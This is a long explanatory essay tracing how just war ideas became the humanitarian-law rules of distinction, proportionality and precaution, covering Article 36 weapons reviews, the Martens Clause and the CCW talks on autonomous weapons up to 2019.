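# Just war principles in humanitarian law and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

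## How distinction, proportionality and precaution became treaty law, up to 1977

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of which side had the right to start it. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL and prepares drafts for its development, uses this definition. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC counts mines, certain loitering munitions and some close-in defensive guns as autonomous weapons.

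States have no treaty on autonomous weapons as a class, and in November 2026 they had not decided whether to write a binding one. The main limits come from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Its rules regulate attacks, meaning acts of violence against the adversary in offence or defence, so they cover attacks with weapons its drafters had not imagined. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and call off unlawful attacks.

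### The just war background

Ideas related to all three rules appear in Christian writing on war, which treats the right to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) separately from right conduct in war (*jus in bello*). In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote mostly about the right to go to war, which he said required a sovereign's authority, a just cause and a right intention. His contribution to the ethics of fighting came from a discussion of private self-defence. He argued that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended, and that a man defending his life may kill his assailant so long as he uses no more force than he needs. Later theologians developed this into the doctrine of double effect, which allows a person to cause harm that he foresees but does not intend, provided that the act is otherwise permissible, the harm is not the means to the good end, and the good is weighty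 enough to justify the harm.

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who lectured at Salamanca in 1539, held that soldiers may never kill the innocent on purpose, a requirement philosophers call discrimination. He presumed children, women, farmers and clergy to be innocent. Soldiers might still bombard a fortress knowing that some innocent people inside would die, but Vitoria limited this with a recognisable proportionality rule, under which they should not bombard it if it mattered little to the outcome of the war and sheltered many innocent people and few guilty ones.

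In 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius reported that the law of nations let a belligerent kill almost anyone on enemy soil with impunity, including women and children. He then urged commanders to spare them as a matter of conscience.

Unlike this tradition, the modern law binds both sides equally. Vitoria held that the just side had rights in war that the unjust side lacked, whereas the preamble of the Protocol rules out any distinction based on the causes the parties espouse. The older view had not died out by 1977. The sixth volume of the Swiss Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978) contains a statement by Madagascar's delegate that an aggressor bears a much greater responsibility under humanitarian law than its victim, and that the proportionality clause should therefore not hamper a country liberating its own territory. The Protocol contains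 no such exception.

The law also departs from double effect by judging proportionality on the harm an attacker should expect, rather than on what the attacker intends. A commander who wants only to destroy a bridge and sincerely regrets the expected civilian deaths still breaks the rule if those deaths would be excessive. Intention keeps a smaller role in the law, for instance in the ban on violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

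Historians disagree about how much of the treaty descends from the theologians. James Turner Johnson, an American scholar of the just war tradition, treated the modern law of war as one of the forms in which that tradition survived. Alexander (2015), in *A short history of international humanitarian law*, rejects the view that IHL is the heir to a long continuum of codes. On Alexander's account, the term first appeared in the 1970s, through the work of various actors with different aims. Much of the 1977 text stayed vague and contested, and international lawyers, following human rights organisations, declared the Protocol authoritative only at the end of the century. Other historians think a starting date in the 1970s is ahistorical. I firmly favour the longer view of the rules' content, if only because the wording can be traced from text to text, but Alexander has the stronger case on their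 authority, since states had left several of the earlier texts unratified. The ICRC, in *The 1977 Protocols*, described the progress on the conduct of hostilities as the "major breakthrough" of the treaty.

### From the Lieber Code to resolution 2444

The written history of these principles begins with a code that the Union Army issued to its soldiers in 1863, during the American Civil War. Written by Francis Lieber, a professor in New York, it told troops to spare the unarmed citizen "as much as the exigencies of war will admit", and it accepted the deaths of people other than armed enemies where these were "incidentally unavoidable". The code therefore included distinction and recognised incidental harm, but it set no upper limit on that harm. Five years later, the St Petersburg Declaration banned small explosive bullets on the general ground that the only legitimate object of states in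 war is to weaken the enemy's military forces.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 barred the bombardment of undefended towns and required commanders to do all in their power to warn the authorities before bombarding a defended one, except in an assault. The Regulations treated a town as defended or undefended as a whole. If it was defended, they protected certain buildings, such as hospitals and churches, but did not limit bombardment to military targets.

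Aircraft made that test useless, because a bomber could reach a factory far behind any defended line. A commission of jurists proposed a replacement at The Hague in 1923. Under its draft rules, airmen could bomb only a military objective, defined as one whose destruction would give the attacker a distinct military advantage, and had to refrain if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. No state ratified the rules, so no treaty specifically governed the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 did not fill the gap. The Fourth Convention mainly protects civilians in enemy hands and contains few rules to protect civilians from enemy bombing.

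In 1956 the ICRC proposed draft rules to fill this gap. They required an attacker to identify the target, to choose between equivalent targets the one that would endanger civilians less, and to refrain from attacking if civilian losses would be disproportionate to the military advantage. The draft also restricted weapons with uncontrollable effects, including radioactive ones. The nuclear powers disliked this restriction, and governments let the draft lapse. The UN General Assembly returned to the subject in 1968 with resolution 2444, which affirmed that attackers must not target the civilian population as such and must at all times distinguish it from people taking part in the hostilities. The resolution did not address proportionality, which was still the most contentious of the three rules when states met to negotiate.

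### The diplomatic conference of 1974 to 1977

Delegates in Geneva worked from the ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973). They met as the Vietnam War and the European empires were ending, and the United States Delegation (1974) complained in a classified report that the Swiss hosts seemed ill prepared for the "politicization" of the conference.

The ICRC draft prohibited attacks expected to cause civilian losses "disproportionate to the direct and substantial military advantage anticipated". In March 1974 several delegations, mostly from socialist and newly independent states, asked to delete those words. Their speeches are in volume 14 of the *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978). East Germany's delegate objected that the clause made the protection of civilians depend on the subjective decision of a single military commander.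 Poland's delegate said that nobody could conceivably compare civilian suffering with military advantage. Iraq's delegate thought it impossible to prove that an expected advantage was disproportionate, and North Korea's delegate feared that the clause would give war criminals a pretext. Romania, Egypt and Uganda also opposed it.

Canada's delegate replied that if the law forbade all incidental harm, a single civilian standing near a major military objective might deter an attack on it. This is a strong point, because an absolute ban would have given defenders a reason to keep civilians close to their guns, and attackers a reason to ignore the treaty. Sweden and Norway took a position in between. They accepted a proportionality test only for losses in the immediate vicinity of the objective, and Norway wanted an absolute prohibition on attacks that might cause losses further away. Sweden's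 Hans Blix supported strict limits by arguing that terror raids and area bombardment had achieved little of military value in the history of air warfare.

The final text kept the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage, but "excessive" replaced "disproportionate", and the advantage had to be "concrete and direct". The reports of Committee III, the part of the conference that drafted the rules on attacks, show that its working group settled the wording first in the article on precautions and then carried it over to the article on protecting civilians. States did not define "excessive" and left its application to the people who plan attacks, which East Germany's delegate had objected to. The seven opponents named above nevertheless voted for the article in 1977.

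Delegations also explained "feasible", the word that qualifies most of the precautions, in speeches rather than in the treaty. In the plenary debates published by the Federal Political Department, the British delegate read it as what was workable or practicable in all the circumstances of the moment, especially those bearing on the success of military operations, and Turkey's reading was similar. The Dutch delegate also took it to mean practicable or practically possible, but did not single out military success. The difference matters to a pilot who could identify a target better by flying lower, but at greater risk. Britain and the Netherlands agreed that the military advantage is the one expected from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it.

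In 1977 the plenary adopted Article 48 by consensus. It passed Article 51 by 77 votes to 1, with 16 abstentions, Article 52 by 79 to none, with 7 abstentions, and Article 57 by 90 to none, with 4 abstentions. France cast the only vote against Article 51. Its delegate argued that the provisions on indiscriminate attacks were too complex for an army defending its own territory, because nobody could fix the limits of a "specific military objective" in large towns and forests, where troops and civilians mingle. In 1974, by contrast, several socialist states had thought these provisions too lenient toward commanders. Austria and Switzerland doubted that junior officers could carry out in combat the duties that Article 57 places on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

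The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties either. Russia and China are. Britain ratified it only in 1998, with statements on how it interpreted the text. France, which had announced its "most categorical reservations" in 1977, acceded in April 2001 with reservations and interpretative declarations, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook.

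Customary law, the general practice that states accept as law, also binds states outside the treaty to the three rules. The ICRC finds that custom contains rules on the conduct of hostilities parallel to the Protocol's, for civil wars as well as wars between states. In 1977 the British delegate called the ban on attacking civilians existing customary law, but described proportionality as a concept that was "rapidly becoming accepted". The United States now accepts all three principles as binding, though it disputes some of the Protocol's details.

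### What the four articles require

Under the basic rule in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives.

Article 51 applies this to people. It forbids attacks on civilians, who lose their protection only for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. It then forbids indiscriminate attacks, of which it describes three kinds:

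- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a method or means that nobody can direct at one;
- attacks with a method or means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

The article gives two further examples of indiscriminate attacks. One is bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target. The other, which sets out the proportionality rule, is an attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental civilian deaths, civilian injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The article also bans reprisals against civilians and the use of civilians as shields. A violation by one side does not release the other from its duties.

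Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it passes two tests. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. A tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature, but a school becomes one only if, for example, troops fire from it. Committee III chose "definite" after rejecting seven other adjectives, including "distinct", the word used in 1923. If there is doubt whether a house, school or place of worship is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The committee rejected an exception for troops in contact with the enemy.

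Article 57 turns these prohibitions into a sequence of duties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and must refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive. Anyone in a position to do so must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose attack seems least dangerous to civilians. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges states to review new weapons, and the Protocol also restates the Martens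 Clause on humanity and public conscience.

### A munitions depot beside housing

Suppose an officer is planning an air strike on a depot that holds artillery shells. A block of flats stands eighty metres away. About forty people sleep there, and most are out by late morning.

The officer starts by verifying the target. A depot full of shells is a military objective by nature, but the report that identified it is three days old, and the enemy may have emptied it since. If a reconnaissance drone is available, checking the depot again is feasible, so the officer must order a check. An empty depot might still be a military objective if the enemy were about to refill it, but destroying a building abandoned for good would offer no definite advantage.

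The proportionality rule next requires comparing the expected harm with the advantage of the attack. The harm includes the blast from the stored shells as well as the bomb, since an officer who bombs ammunition can foresee that it will explode. The advantage is concrete and direct because the depot supplies the guns that are to support an enemy assault in two days. A hope that the explosion will dishearten the townspeople does not count as an advantage.

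The officer must also look for a less harmful way to do the same thing. A strike at eleven in the morning puts fewer residents at risk than one at midnight. A small guided bomb may achieve the same result as a salvo of unguided ones, and a fuse that delays detonation until the bomb is inside the building may contain some of the blast. A warning would let the residents leave, but the circumstances may not permit one if it might also let the enemy move the shells. If the enemy's guns depend on a single road bridge with no houses near it, and destroying the bridge would bring a similar advantage, the officer must attack the bridge instead.

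If these choices cut the expected deaths from thirty to two, the officer still has to judge whether two deaths, the injuries and the wrecked flats would be excessive, because taking precautions does not make every remaining loss lawful. If the officer decides they would not be excessive and the aircraft takes off, the duty to take precautions continues. If the pilot then sees a crowd gathering outside the flats, the strike can go ahead only if the harm now expected would still not be excessive. The residents keep their protection even if the enemy has broken its own duty, under Article 58, to keep military objectives away from housing as far as feasible.

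No article sets a number of civilian deaths per soldier, or per tonne of ammunition, at which harm becomes excessive. Killing thirty civilians to destroy a few crates of shells would be unlawful on almost any reading, while breaking a few windows to destroy an army's main stock would not. Competent officers may disagree about cases between these. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying General Stanislav Galić for the siege of Sarajevo, asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

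## Article 36 weapons reviews and the Martens Clause

The rules on attacks apply to individual strikes and depend on what the people who ordered them could have expected. A state deciding whether to build or buy a weapon faces a more general question, often about a weapon that no treaty mentions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to check new weapons against the law that already binds it. The Martens Clause, in Article 1(2) of the same protocol, keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

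### The duty to review, and the committee that failed

Article 36 applies when a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The party must determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that applies to it, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Each party decides how to make this determination.

Lawyers disagree about how new this duty was. Natalia Jevglevskaja, of the University of New South Wales, compared thirteen earlier instruments on weapons and found no provision that resembled Article 36. She also found no unequivocal evidence in the records of the 1974 to 1977 conference of why states adopted it. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) treats the article as codifying the customary duty to carry out one's legal obligations in good faith. Both views can be right, since states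 have always had reason to check that their weapons were legal, even though no earlier treaty had required them to do so before buying.

Many governments at the conference wanted an international check as well. Mexico and a group of mostly developing countries proposed a standing committee of 31 states, which would have recommended bans or limits on conventional weapons that caused superfluous injury or had indiscriminate effects. Mexico's delegate said civilians had made up half the victims of the Second World War and about 80 per cent of those in Korea and Vietnam. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France opposed the plan. The Soviet and French delegates thought limits on weapons belonged in disarmament talks, and the British delegate complained that the committee's criteria left out military and political considerations. On 31 May 1977 the proposal won 59 votes to 32, with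 10 abstentions, just short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

In 1980, states adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for different types of weapon. Its parties decide by consensus. The treaty created no body to examine individual weapons, leaving that task to the states that build or buy them.

### A review of a loitering munition

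Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensor detects an air-defence radar and then dives on the radar. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), published by the ICRC, describes how a review would run. The ministry would need a review even if other armies had flown the munition for years, because Article 36 covers any weapon that is new to the state.

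The reviewer first checks whether customary law or a treaty that binds the state specifically bans the munition. Such bans exist for poison, expanding bullets and blinding lasers, among others, but none applies to this munition.

The reviewer next applies the general rules. The rule against unnecessary suffering requires comparing the wounds and death rate the weapon will cause with its military purpose. The result depends on the warhead and would be the same if a pilot had aimed it. Autonomy matters much more to the rule against indiscriminate weapons, which requires that the user be able to direct the munition at a specific military objective and limit its effects. To apply this rule, the reviewer needs to know how often the sensor mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one, how large an area the munition searches, and what happens to the warhead if the munition finds no target.

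The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use. A state need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A munition may pass review for use over open desert but fail for use over a city. The reviewer can then approve it on conditions, which the armed forces should write into their rules of engagement. If neither treaty nor customary law settles the matter, Lawand's last step is to consider the weapon under the Martens Clause.

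A state must review an approved munition again if it modifies the munition in a way that alters its function, or if it joins a new treaty that may affect the munition. British and Norwegian reviewers also consider likely future law, which keeps a ministry from buying a weapon that a treaty is about to ban.

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but few are known to carry out these reviews. In 2006 Lawand listed only six states that had shown the ICRC the instruments setting up their reviews: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and Britain told the ICRC that they carried out reviews under internal instructions, which they did not release. Other states, including Switzerland, have since set up procedures, though the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* still says that "only a few" countries are known to have formal mechanisms. The United States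 and Sweden began their reviews in 1974, before the Protocol existed, and the United States has continued without ratifying it.

Parties can ask one another about their procedures, but no state has to publish its reviewers' conclusions, and states rarely do. Most known review mechanisms are also within the defence ministry, the department seeking the weapon. A committee of military lawyers, doctors and engineers may still reject a weapon, but outsiders have little way of knowing how often that happens.

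### Software that changes after approval

Machine learning complicates this procedure because a reviewer approves a weapon as it functions at the time, and learning can change how it functions. The ICRC holds that a state must carry out a new review whenever learning changes how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. If the loitering munition's software kept adjusting itself to its sensor data from the battlefield, nobody would have reviewed the version that attacked on the tenth day. The ICRC also thinks that a reviewer must be able to understand and predict the system, which is hard when its behaviour comes from millions of learned parameters rather than written rules.

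Freezing the software in advance does not guarantee that test results will carry over to war, because an enemy can change the conditions with jamming, decoys or hacking. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Even if a sensor chooses no wrong targets in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, and that estimate holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

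Defenders of national reviews reply that testing can manage both problems. The developer can freeze the software before deployment, treat every update as a modification and repeat the tests on it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and more testing after later changes. Freezing the software deals well with the problem of learning in the field, although the army loses any advantage it hoped to gain from that learning. It helps less with unfamiliar conditions, for which the reviewer's best tool is a narrow approval, for instance only against listed types of radar, within a set area and for no more than an hour. Here too, outsiders cannot easily check whether commanders keep to such limits.

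The ICRC thinks that rigorous weapons reviews would already impose many of the limits it wants, but that they cannot replace international rules because states disagree about what existing law requires. Careful reviewers in two states could apply the same articles to the same munition and reach opposite results.

### From an argument about occupation to Article 1(2)

The Martens Clause is the last step in a weapons review and the one lawyers agree on least. It dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates failed to agree on the status of civilians who took up arms, as Rupert Ticehurst explains in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (1997). *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* (Crawford, 2006) describes a dispute over whether people who resisted an occupying army were legitimate combatants or criminals. The large military powers preferred to treat them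 as criminals. Smaller states such as Belgium, which were more likely to be occupied than to occupy others, did not want to give up their citizens' right to resist.

Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, broke the deadlock by reading out a declaration that both camps could accept. It provided that, until states had a more complete code, people in cases the new regulations did not cover would remain under the principles of international law derived from custom, "the laws of humanity, and the requirements ...". The conference put this in the preamble to its convention on land warfare, though the dispute had not been about new weapons.

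In 1949 states copied the clause into the Geneva Conventions' articles on withdrawal, so that a government leaving a convention could not claim to be free of all law. In 1977 they put it in the opening article of the Protocol, where it applies to everything that follows. The ICRC's commentary gave two reasons for including it. First, no code can be complete, so people should not assume that whatever the treaties do not forbid is allowed. Second, the principles should continue to apply whatever technology came later. Versions of the clause also appear in the preambles of most weapons treaties since 1925, including the CCW.

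### Whether the clause can ban a weapon

On the narrowest reading, the clause is only a reminder that custom still binds states on matters that treaties do not cover. Britain argued this in 1995, after the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. It accepted that a weapon could be unlawful even if no treaty banned it, but said that anyone who called it unlawful still had to point to a rule of custom. Russia, whose delegate had proposed the clause, told the court that the clause was now redundant because the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had supplied a complete code of the laws of war.

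Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, objects that the narrow reading gives the words about humanity and conscience no effect, whereas lawyers normally read a treaty so that each term has some effect. This is a fair objection. However, the clause places people under principles of international law *derived from* humanity and conscience, not directly under humanity or conscience, and it does not explain who is to derive those principles.

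Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist and the first president of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, thought judges should use the Martens Clause to interpret rules of humanitarian law that were in doubt, choosing the reading that fits general standards of humanity and the demands of public conscience. He presided over the chamber that did this in the *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, which used the clause to interpret the duties of precaution in a way that narrowed the attacker's discretion and widened the protection of civilians. If a court had to decide whether "feasible" precautions included a human check before an autonomous weapon struck, Cassese's method would favour the check wherever it was practicable. The Lieber Institute's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* likewise treats the clause as a tool for updating the ICRC's study of customary law, and would not codify it there as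 a rule.

On the boldest reading of the Martens Clause, humanity and conscience are law in their own right, so a weapon that offends either is illegal even if no other rule forbids it. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg gave this view some support when it said the clause made them a "legal yardstick" for cases that specific provisions did not cover. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana adopted the view in his dissent from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and concluded from it that using them was unlawful.

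The majority praised the clause but did not go as far as Shahabuddeen. As Lawand records, the court found that the clause was part of customary law, that its continuing existence was "not to be doubted", and that it had proved effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the court found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaty or custom. It thought that their use would generally break humanitarian law. The judges then split seven to seven on a paragraph that left open the case of a state whose survival was at stake, and the president's casting vote carried it. The court never rejected Shahabuddeen's reading. Still, nuclear weapons were an obvious candidate for a ban if the clause could impose one by itself, so the opinion is better evidence for Cassese's view than for Shahabuddeen's.

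### The argument from human dignity

Human Rights Watch applied the Martens Clause to "fully autonomous weapons" in *Heed the Call* (2018), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. These weapons would select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch believed they did not yet exist. Its argument therefore does not cover the weapons already in use that fit the ICRC's definition.

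Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate the principles of humanity. It says that people treat one another humanely out of compassion, which machines do not feel. Soldiers can also limit killing by judging each situation as it arises, whereas developers cannot program a weapon for every situation in advance. Most soldiers also have an innate reluctance to kill. These points are partly predictions about how machines will perform, so better machines could weaken them. The argument from dignity is meant to hold even if machines improve. On this view, a weapon that spared civilians more reliably than soldiers do would still reduce its target to an object, because it could not appreciate the value of the life it took.

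An artillery shell cannot appreciate the value of a life either. If dignity is at stake when a shell kills, it must depend on the decision of the person who fired it. Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that a gunner at least decides to attack a particular position, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC points out, does not choose the particular person or object that will trigger the strike, or its time and place. The difference is real but one of degree, since gunners and bomber crews have always killed people they never saw, and the law lets them do so if the target is lawful. The argument is most persuasive about machines that select human beings by their shape or movement. It hardly applies to a munition that homes in on a radar, even though the radar's crew may die.

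Human Rights Watch accepts that experts disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause, and it does not rest its case entirely on the boldest reading. It claims only that states must "at a minimum" weigh the factors the clause names, and it asks them to adopt a treaty. It cites as precedent the 1995 CCW protocol against blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had fielded the weapons. Appeals to conscience helped bring about that ban, but the governments concerned still thought they needed a protocol.

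### Polls as evidence of public conscience

*Heed the Call* also cites opinion surveys, which campaigners have used to show what the public conscience dictates. An early one came from the Open Roboethics initiative, a group at the University of British Columbia. *Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned* (Corpuz-Bosshart, 2015) reports that 67 per cent of respondents wanted an international ban. Just over a thousand people from 54 countries responded, an average of about twenty per country, which is far too few to represent any of them.

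The market research company Ipsos later ran three larger surveys, the last two for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a ban.

| Ipsos survey | Countries | Opposed | Not opposed or in favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Late 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The last survey polled 20,505 adults online, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Amnesty International, a member of the campaign, took the rise between 2017 and 2018 as a sign of growing opposition, but the countries surveyed had changed, so some of the rise may have come from the added countries.

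Opposition varied widely between countries. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (Ipsos, 2019) reports that in 2018 opposition reached 78 per cent in Turkey and 74 per cent in South Korea, while half of Indian respondents were in favour. Amnesty International reports opposition of 60 per cent in China, 59 per cent in Russia and 52 per cent in the United States. Opposition varied more by age than by sex. In the last survey, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that 54 per cent of people under 35 were opposed, compared with 69 per cent of those aged 50 to 74.

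The wording may also have affected the answers. Human Rights Watch (2021) reproduces the question, which began by telling respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons and that, unlike current drones, they would select and attack targets without human intervention. This introduction is accurate, but it raises the moral issue before asking for an opinion. In another poll for the campaign, YouGov asked people in ten European countries about a ban instead of about use. Swissinfo's *Poll* reports that only 13 per cent thought their country should not support one.

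Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, tested how far such opinions depend on context in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He ran two survey experiments on Americans, varying what he told them about the weapons. Support for developing them rose significantly when respondents heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents became much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that researchers should be modest in their claims about what the public thinks of a technology it hardly knows. The last Ipsos interviews took place a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made drone warfare familiar, so they too may be a poor guide to current opinion.

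Even a perfect poll would measure opinion, whereas the Martens Clause refers to the dictates of conscience. If a majority came to favour torturing prisoners, nobody would conclude that the law had become more permissive. The most useful survey figure is therefore about people's reasons. In 2018, two-thirds of those opposed to the weapons said that they would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to ...". That looks like a judgement of conscience, but only about 40 per cent of all respondents expressed it.

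Human Rights Watch gives less weight to polls than to open letters from experts, who have considered the matter at length, and it also counts the positions of governments. Shahabuddeen wanted authoritative sources and looked to General Assembly resolutions. His method would give polls little weight compared with the votes of states, and the Assembly adopted no resolution on autonomous weapons until 2023.

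## The first talks on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2019

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called on states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, eleven years before the Assembly's first resolution on them. It argued mainly that such weapons could not follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, which require human judgement. Two days after it came out, the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Human Rights Watch (2013) called the directive, in effect, the world's first moratorium, because for up to ten years it generally allowed only autonomous systems that used non-lethal force, unless senior officials waived the restriction.

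### How the issue reached Geneva

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. It wanted a treaty and national laws to ban fully autonomous weapons before investment and military doctrine made that impossible. Several of its members had helped win the bans on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

In the same month, Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked for something milder. Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killing, wanted each state to suspend work on "lethal autonomous robotics" while a high-level panel studied it. States debated his proposal at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, which was their first discussion of the subject in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss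 UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. (Article 36 is also the name of a campaign group, which took it from the Protocol's provision on weapons reviews.)

The subject then moved to the CCW. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the CCW's 117 parties agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts the following May. The move narrowed the discussion because the CCW deals with weapons of war, while Heyns had also considered the use of such machines outside armed conflict.

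After three informal meetings, from 2014 to 2016, the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the GGE was open to every party, and observer states, international organisations and campaigners could take part. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that states had kept the mandate vague on purpose because they still disagreed about what the problem was.

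By March 2018, 22 countries had endorsed a ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). At the April meeting, a group of African states and the Non-Aligned Movement called for a binding instrument, and Austria proposed that the CCW agree in November to negotiate one. The United States and Britain opposed a ban. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, attributes US opposition to the civilian lives that earlier automation had saved, and British opposition to doubt that such weapons would ever exist.

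### The CCW and its precedents

The CCW has five protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Its parties can add another without reopening the rest of the treaty. But under the consensus rule, one government can block a new protocol or the start of negotiations on one.

Campaigners took most encouragement from the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The ICRC counts it among the most successful weapons treaties, because no government had to give up a weapon it relied on. The protocol is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it prohibits only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and leaves armies free to use lasers against equipment. Autonomy, by contrast, is a way of operating many kinds of weapon, some of which navies and armies have used for decades.

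CCW states restricted mines in 1980, and in 1996 they added duties such as fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long some mines stay active. Most states still thought these rules too weak for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they agreed on a complete ban outside the CCW. In 2008 states banned most cluster munitions, also outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore faced a choice between negotiating in the CCW, which included the main military powers but gave each of them a veto, and negotiating a stronger treaty elsewhere that those powers might ignore.

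Both treaties bear directly on autonomy. The mine ban outlaws a crude autonomous weapon, while the cluster munitions treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. Here the drafters treated a sensor that finds its own target as a safeguard for civilians.

### Frightened soldiers and unfrightened machines

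The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, started from the poor record of human soldiers, who kill civilians out of revenge, frustration or fear, or because commanders want a high body count. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot at once, since waiting could get him killed. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire when in doubt. Arkin also thought that machines could avoid the common human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs. He cited the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argued that if robots came to obey the law better than soldiers, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

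Arkin hedged this claim more than his critics sometimes acknowledged. He had tested his prototype only in simulation, expected success "not soon and not easily", and supported Heyns's call for a moratorium. In a later exchange, he limited the idea to specialised missions, such as countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, and to high-intensity wars between states.

Human Rights Watch replied that emotions can also restrain killing, and that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the person's intentions, "something a robot could not do". Heyns thought the answer was "probably less absolute". He thought a weapon that only returned fire on a conventional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

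Heyns made the stronger argument, because machine perception has improved greatly since 2012. But Arkin's argument also has a gap. Removing fear and revenge removes some causes of civilian deaths, but a machine without emotions can still mistake a tractor for a launcher. Waiting to confirm each target would also give up much of the speed that armies want from autonomy.

### The American case for existing law

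The United States' reply did not depend on sophisticated machines. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) points out that the law has never required a weapon to make legal judgements. The person who fires a homing missile, not the missile, must decide whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Autonomous weapons are therefore not unlawful merely because they cannot weigh lives against military advantage, since no weapon can.

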